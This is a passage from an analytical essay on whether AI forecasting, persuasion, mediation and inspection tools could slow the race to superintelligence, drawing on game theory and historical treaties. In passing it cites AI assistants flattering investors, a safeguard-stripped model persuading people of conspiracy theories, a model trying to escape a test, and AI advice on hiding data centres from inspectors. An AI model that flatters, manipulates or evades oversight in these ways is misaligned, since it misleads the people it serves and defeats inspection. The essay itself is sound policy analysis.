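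Made-up numbers show how the trade rule works. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 3 and its own cuts benefit it by 1. Staying out costs it up to 4 in lost trade, in proportion to the share of other countries that have joined. Joining is then worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 when 20 percent have joined, which is less than it costs, and 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 when 80 percent have. Above 50 percent, every remaining country has a reason to join. The trade rule has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the two-thirds requirement carries the treaty past the tipping point. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after countries had agreed on the fund for developing countries, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

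### Which corrections changed conduct

| Case | What corrected the mistake | What else changed the payoffs | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Captured papers, 1944 | Japan and the Soviet Union gave the bomb new uses | Finished it, though one scientist left |
| Missile gap | Satellites and a spy, 1960–61 | Little on the American side | Built 1,000 Minutemen, fewer than the Air Force wanted |
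| Missile defences | Expert argument, 1960s | Soviet parity and cheaper ways to attack | Limited defences but added warheads |
| Ozone | Atmospheric science, 1974–88 | Substitutes, trade rules and payments | Phased out CFCs |

Leaders did not hold back in either of the first two cases after learning that a rival was weak. The news removed the reason they had given in public, but they had others. Similarly, proof that China is far behind in chips, or is not racing for superintelligence at all, might reassure American officials without slowing them down.

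People changed course more when they learned that their own actions would hurt them, as missile defences and CFCs both threatened to do. AI developers would be making the same kind of mistake if they underestimated the chance of losing control of their own systems. But in both earlier cases restraint also became cheaper or easier to check, so neither case shows that knowledge alone would have been enough. DuPont's reversal over three weeks in March 1988 is the best evidence that knowledge can change a decision once stopping costs little.

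Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially since they are famous partly because of how they ended. Other cases could make treaties look much worse. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

AI also lacks several things that helped in the successful cases. DuPont could sell its customers another gas, but nobody has a safe substitute that would give governments or companies what they hope to gain from superintelligence. Satellites can photograph a radar or a data centre, but not the model running in the data centre. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the ozone layer could recover from the delay. In September 2026, by contrast, Amodei wrote of a danger 6 to 12 months away.

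## What understanding supplied by AI could change under each diagnosis

AI systems may be able to uncover the truth about a danger or a rival much faster than atmospheric scientists and spy satellites once did, and some people hope this will slow the AI race. The reason developers and states are racing determines what the systems would have to uncover and who would have to hear about it.

| Why the actor races | What AI would have to supply | Who needs it |
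|---|---|---|
| It underestimates the danger | A risk estimate that it trusts | The actor alone, if the truth is bad enough to stop for whatever rivals do; otherwise all actors, as common knowledge |
| It misjudges its rival | A forecast of what the rival would do if it held back | Both sides, as common knowledge |
| It is in a collective action problem | Ways to check compliance, and an agreement worth keeping | All parties, and whoever punishes cheating |
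| It holds a motivated belief | Evidence that it can't easily avoid | Each actor, preferably while others are visibly stopping |
| It accepts the risk knowingly | An estimate of what waiting would gain | The actor itself, or people who can restrain it |

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, proposes speeding up the development of AI for forecasting, negotiation, treaty verification, and safety research. AI is advancing so quickly that getting a tool a few months early might mean having it before the danger it is meant to address. Anyone can also build a helpful tool without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often takes consensus. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30 percent of people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

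These proposals cover both diagnoses. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) starts from the view that humanity doesn't know what it is doing with AI, which is the ignorance diagnosis stated plainly. The 2025 essay also says that local incentives sometimes keep groups from outcomes that would benefit everyone, such as going slowly enough with AI.

### One estimate, delivered in three ways

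Suppose two labs believe that the risk of losing control is 5 percent, and an AI system correctly works out that it is 20 percent. As before, doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is 5 percent, but in a stag hunt if it is 20 percent. In the stag hunt, by the assurance formula, each lab should pause if it is more than 44 percent sure that the other will.

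If only lab A gets the estimate, it knows that B still believes the 5 percent figure and will build. A's expected payoff is −1.8 if it builds too and −2.6 if it pauses, so it builds.

If both labs get the estimate privately, each reasons as A did and both build, although both would now prefer a mutual pause. Suspecting that the other lab has seen the estimate may not be enough to change this. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B has seen it, A can be at most 40 percent sure that B will pause, which is slightly too low for A to pause. If B learns through a leak that A has the estimate, but A doesn't know about the leak, A still expects B to build, so A builds. B can work this out, so B builds too.

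If the labs get the estimate publicly, each knows that the other has it and that the other knows this too. A mutual pause then becomes an equilibrium, but a mutual race is also one, and neither lab can tell from the estimate alone which to expect. A public estimate would work better with a proposed date for the pause and a way to check that both labs have paused.

The result depends on what is true. In the last column below, the risk is 20 percent with a lone builder and 35 percent in a race between two hurried labs.

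| Who gets the estimate | Risk is 8% | Risk is 20% | Risk is 20% alone, 35% in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A only | Both build | Both build | A pauses, B builds |
| Both, privately | Both build | Both build | Both pause |
| Both, publicly | Both build | Both pause if each is at least 44% sure of the other | Both pause |

In the last column, A can expect −3.15 from joining a race and −2.6 from letting B build alone, so it pauses whatever B does. If each lab learns this privately, both pause, even if neither trusts the other or knows that the other has learned it. An AI analyst could therefore do more good by working out how much of the danger comes from haste than by refining the estimate of the total danger.

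If both labs trust the same outside forecaster, their private estimates of the danger could become nearly public, because each lab can ask it and know roughly what the other would be told. Asking costs little. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave 7 percent after five minutes, for $8, and a competing company's system gave 8.8 percent. But the forecaster would have to be independent of both labs, because each has reason to distrust a warning that comes from the other.

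### How good the forecasts are

AI forecasters have improved greatly since 2025. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September, according to AFP.

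The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and cites a large human lead on Metaculus that has since disappeared. Good Judgment also has an interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

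Most questions in these contests are about elections, prices and other events that will be settled within months. Nobody can score a forecast of the chance that a lab will lose control of superintelligence in time to use the result. An AI forecaster could still build a record on related questions, such as whether the next model will try to escape from a test or when a rival's data centre will open. A lab that had seen it get fifty of those right would have some reason to take its estimate of the chance of losing control seriously, though the lab would be extrapolating from one kind of question to another.

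Alexander's reaction shows how easily someone can set such an estimate aside. He asked two AI forecasters for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got estimates of 1 percent and 2.2 percent. People in his movement have put a lot of money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters are not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's failure to trust them.

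He may well be right about the question. But a lab director who disliked an estimate of 20 percent could say the same thing, and the forecaster's record would not show whether the director was right.

### Forecasting a rival

A government deciding whether to offer China a pause needs to know how China would respond, and it can't learn this from the probability of a treaty. The probability that China pauses *if* the United States offers to can also be misleading. Suppose the United States would make the offer only after a terrible accident. China would then be likely to accept because of the accident, but the same offer made tomorrow might fail. Astral Codex Ten describes this problem with an example about election candidates, and adds that one forecasting company has since built a feature for asking what an action would cause. However, nobody can check the answer if the offer is never made.

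A published forecast about a rival can also change what the rival does. In the example with a 20 percent risk, suppose both labs read and believe a forecast that each has a 60 percent chance of pausing. That is above the 44 percent threshold, so both have reason to pause. If the forecast is 10 percent instead, both have reason to build. In either case, both labs would do what was forecast as more likely. An honest AI forecaster might therefore have to choose between several accurate forecasts, and a pessimistic forecast could keep labs in a stag hunt racing.

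### Leaders who already know

Critics say that the leaders of the race already know enough. An AI adviser that told Amodei the risk was 20 percent would be repeating his own estimate. These critics think the companies need better incentives and that more analysis will only delay changing those incentives.

I think this is mostly right about estimates of the overall risk but mostly wrong about other questions. Amodei changed course in 2026 partly because he changed his mind about how much good a pause could do. He also has to guess how much Anthropic speeds up the field, whether a rival would match a long delay, and what an inspector could detect. Better answers to those questions could change what the company does even if its estimate of the danger stays the same.

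The criticism is weaker when applied to governments, because senior officials have more to learn than the heads of AI companies do. But they may not ask an AI. Alexander is pessimistic, since governments already adopt policies that almost no expert supports, and one more expert may make no difference. People with access to a capable AI still repeat claims that it could quickly refute. He hopes that a record of good predictions will build trust over years, but the race may not leave that much time.

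### Talking people out of their beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a useful test of whether AI can change motivated beliefs. Psychologists have often argued that people believe them to meet a need, such as the need for certainty or the need to feel special. If they are right, facts would do almost nothing to change these beliefs.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether talking with an AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs in 2,190 believers. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory and responded to their particular evidence. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first study and by 12.3 points more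 in the second. A follow-up to the first study two months later found no sign that the effect had faded.

So evidence can change even beliefs that seem to serve a purpose. But belief fell by only about 6 points among people who said the conspiracy theory was extremely important to their worldview. A founder's belief that the world is safer with their company in the race is probably similarly important to theirs. Founders also profit from that belief, while people rarely profit from believing the moon landing was faked.

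AI also has less effect when the facts are still unclear. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the same kind of conversation within days of the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events was about 7 points lower afterward than among people who had discussed something else. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advising caution. People who had discussed that attempt were less suspicious about a second one two months later, but the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church. The danger from superintelligence resembles these cases more than the old conspiracy theories,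 because few facts about it are settled.

AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure of with an AI that argued either for it or against it. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as higher in quality. AI companies and their critics could therefore both use AI to persuade people, and listeners would have trouble telling which side's AI was honest.

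When the researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. A rule like this could make AI advice about the race more trustworthy, provided that listeners can confirm the adviser is following it, since a company that runs its own adviser can switch the rule off.

### An adviser that the leader chooses

Unlike the participants in these experiments, leaders can choose which AI they consult, and many will ask an ordinary assistant rather than one that will argue with them. Research on financial misconceptions, described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, found that an AI designed to push back could produce lasting corrections. But an off-the-shelf model did only about as well as a text box that asked people to reflect on why they held the belief.

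Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, compared human and AI replies to the same posts about individual stocks on a Reddit forum. A language model estimated how likely each stock was to rise, both from the post alone and from the post with a reply. Human replies lowered the estimated probability by 0.23 on average, while AI replies raised it by 0.03. Telling the AI to answer as a professional investor closed only about 14 percent of the gap.

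The AI's replies were more optimistic than the human ones even when the post was gloomy, so it wasn't simply agreeing with the user. The raw language model was less optimistic, so the training that turns it into a helpful assistant seems to be part of the cause. The study used a small, old model and measured the tone of replies rather than what investors came to believe, so it can't show how a current model would affect a chief executive. But it does suggest a risk that someone who takes a bold plan to an assistant will hear less doubt than they would from strangers.

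Leong hopes to avoid this by training AI for wisdom. He expects wise AI to help responsible actors more than reckless ones, because reckless actors are less likely to want it, would find it harder to build and wouldn't know what to ask it. Responsible actors could then use it to persuade the others without manipulating them. The experiment with the truth rule gives this some support, since honest arguments remained nearly as persuasive under the rule.

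Leong expects the actors who most need wise advice to ignore it. In the example above, a correct estimate that reaches only the careful lab usually changes nothing. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong prefers to train advisers to imitate people whom the lab considers wise. A lab that thinks winning the race is the responsible course would presumably pick people who agree. An outside panel could choose the people to imitate instead, and include some who think the lab should stop.

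In Bénabou's model, developers ignore bad news because the others carry on, and a more persuasive adviser wouldn't remove that reason either. Required tests might help if the results went to the developer's board, its regulator and its rivals at the same time, and AI could make such tests cheap enough to run on every new model.

### Finding an agreement

Rivals that would both gain from a pause still have to agree on its terms. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after a philosopher of public debate, is the best-tested AI system for finding common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

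1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the winners.
5. The members criticize the statement they like best, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

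The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Disagreement within groups fell after AI mediation but not after unmediated discussion.

A similar system could draft thousands of versions of a pacing agreement and predict which ones Washington, Beijing and the companies would all accept. Forethought suggests a similar search through a large range of possible deals. But participants gave nothing up by endorsing a statement about the voting age, and they couldn't profit from going back on it later. They also had little reason to lie about their opinions, whereas a government bargaining over a deal would have one. Tessler and colleagues point out that people have a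 reason to exaggerate when a mediator adds up how strongly they feel. Using rankings instead reduces the problem, but a government can misreport a ranking too.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation in a setting closer to a conflict. An AI played an angry customer who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey, and 164 people played the seller. Each side had also posted a bad review of the other. The conversations had a human mediator, an AI mediator or no mediator.

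Each side divided 100 points among the issues according to how much it cared about them. The buyer put 57 on the refund, and the average seller put 30 on getting the buyer's review removed. If the seller gives the refund in exchange for the removal, the buyer gets at least 57 points and the seller about 30, while both get nothing if either walks away. The AI mediators proposed more such trades than the human mediators and were better at reducing negative emotion. But the evidence that they produced better deals was only marginally significant, and the human mediators were novices whom the researchers recruited online.

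Both kinds of mediator could see what each side really wanted, which rivals in an AI race hide. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that people could entrust secrets to a secure AI intermediary that wouldn't disclose them. For example, the American and Chinese governments could each tell it whether they would accept a two-year pause if the other did, and it would announce the answers only if both said yes. A government that said yes to an unwilling rival would lose nothing, because the rival would never find out. In a stag hunt, this could bring about an offer that neither president has dared to make, but in a prisoner's dilemma both might say yes and then cheat.

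The two governments would first have to agree on an intermediary, and neither would readily confide in the other's AI. Work on AI tools for real diplomacy is still at an early stage. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* describes a project at Harvard's Belfer Center that aims to design and prototype these tools and has been asking practitioners which problems to work on.

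### Checking and punishing

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs inspectors and penalties. To keep inspections from exposing secrets, Forethought proposes AI inspectors that could examine everything and report only whether a party had broken the rules. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, since a compromised one could be used for spying. None of the experiments above tested this kind of inspection.

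A good inspector could make much weaker penalties sufficient. Take the case of an 8 percent risk, in which a lab that builds while its rival pauses gains 0.2, or a fifth of the value of winning. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching the lab in time, and that catching it ends the project and brings a penalty F. Cheating doesn't pay if

d × F > (1 − d) × 0.2.

If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be 1.8 times the value of winning the race to deter cheating, and no court could impose that. If they catch half, a penalty of a fifth of that value is enough, and if they catch nine in ten, about 2 percent will do. AI could help a lot by raising the share of cheats that inspectors catch, but it can't make a government agree to the penalty.

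Forethought raises the possibility that robust AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty themselves. It also warns that tools that help people coordinate could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making unbreakable commitments could set off a competition to threaten others first or lock humanity into a choice it later regrets.

### Better advice for racing

A selfish lab in a prisoner's dilemma does best by racing, and a cleverer AI adviser will help it race faster. The adviser might suggest which research to keep secret, when to release a model or how to hide a data centre from inspectors. If both labs get equally good advice, neither gains an advantage, but both have less time for safety.

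Even an accurate answer to a harmless question can do damage. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, hostile teams take far greater risks once they learn they are nearly level. In the race game, giving the language model the correct payoffs for each round didn't make it play more safely. A lab would have to ask its AI adviser about more than the next move.

Labs keep their strongest models to themselves, at least at first, so if the best advice comes from the most advanced AI, the leader would have the best strategist. That would give labs another reason to get ahead. Leong offers the hopeful guess that wisdom may not need an especially powerful model, since wise people aren't always the cleverest. If that is true, a good adviser could be available to everyone before the most dangerous systems exist.

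In a stag hunt, by contrast, selfish advice can favour restraint. An adviser that cared only about its lab's payoff would tell the lab to offer a pause, let inspectors in and make sure the rival had seen the same evidence. Giving both sides better strategists would help both to stop. So anyone who wants to slow the race by improving advice should first try to make it a stag hunt, for example through a credible warning or a law that lowers the reward for winning alone. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* concedes that even with excellent tools the challenges might be insurmountable, though people would at least understand what they were facing.

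### When the actor accepts the risk

An actor that knows and accepts the risk won't respond to a better estimate of it, but may respond to an estimate of how quickly safety research is reducing it. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, with a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay for people alive today depends on the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
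|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |

Someone who believed the first row and then learned that the second was correct would switch from launching at once to waiting more than three years, without any change in values. Informing one actor could be enough if that actor had a long lead. An actor with a close rival would also want to delay, but would need the rival to accept the delay too.

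AI could also change the rate by doing the safety research itself, which is one of Forethought's main proposals. In Binder's model, though, a safety advance can prompt the boldest actor to launch.

Some people would launch because they don't mind if AI replaces humanity. A good argument might change their minds, and Forethought's list of useful tools includes AI that helps people with moral reflection. But people could reasonably object to a company's AI trying to improve their values, and no experiment has tested whether it would work on someone who had thought the question through. If a developer holds this view, a clear public estimate of the danger would matter mainly because it would reach voters and regulators, who bear the same risk without having accepted it and can pass laws.
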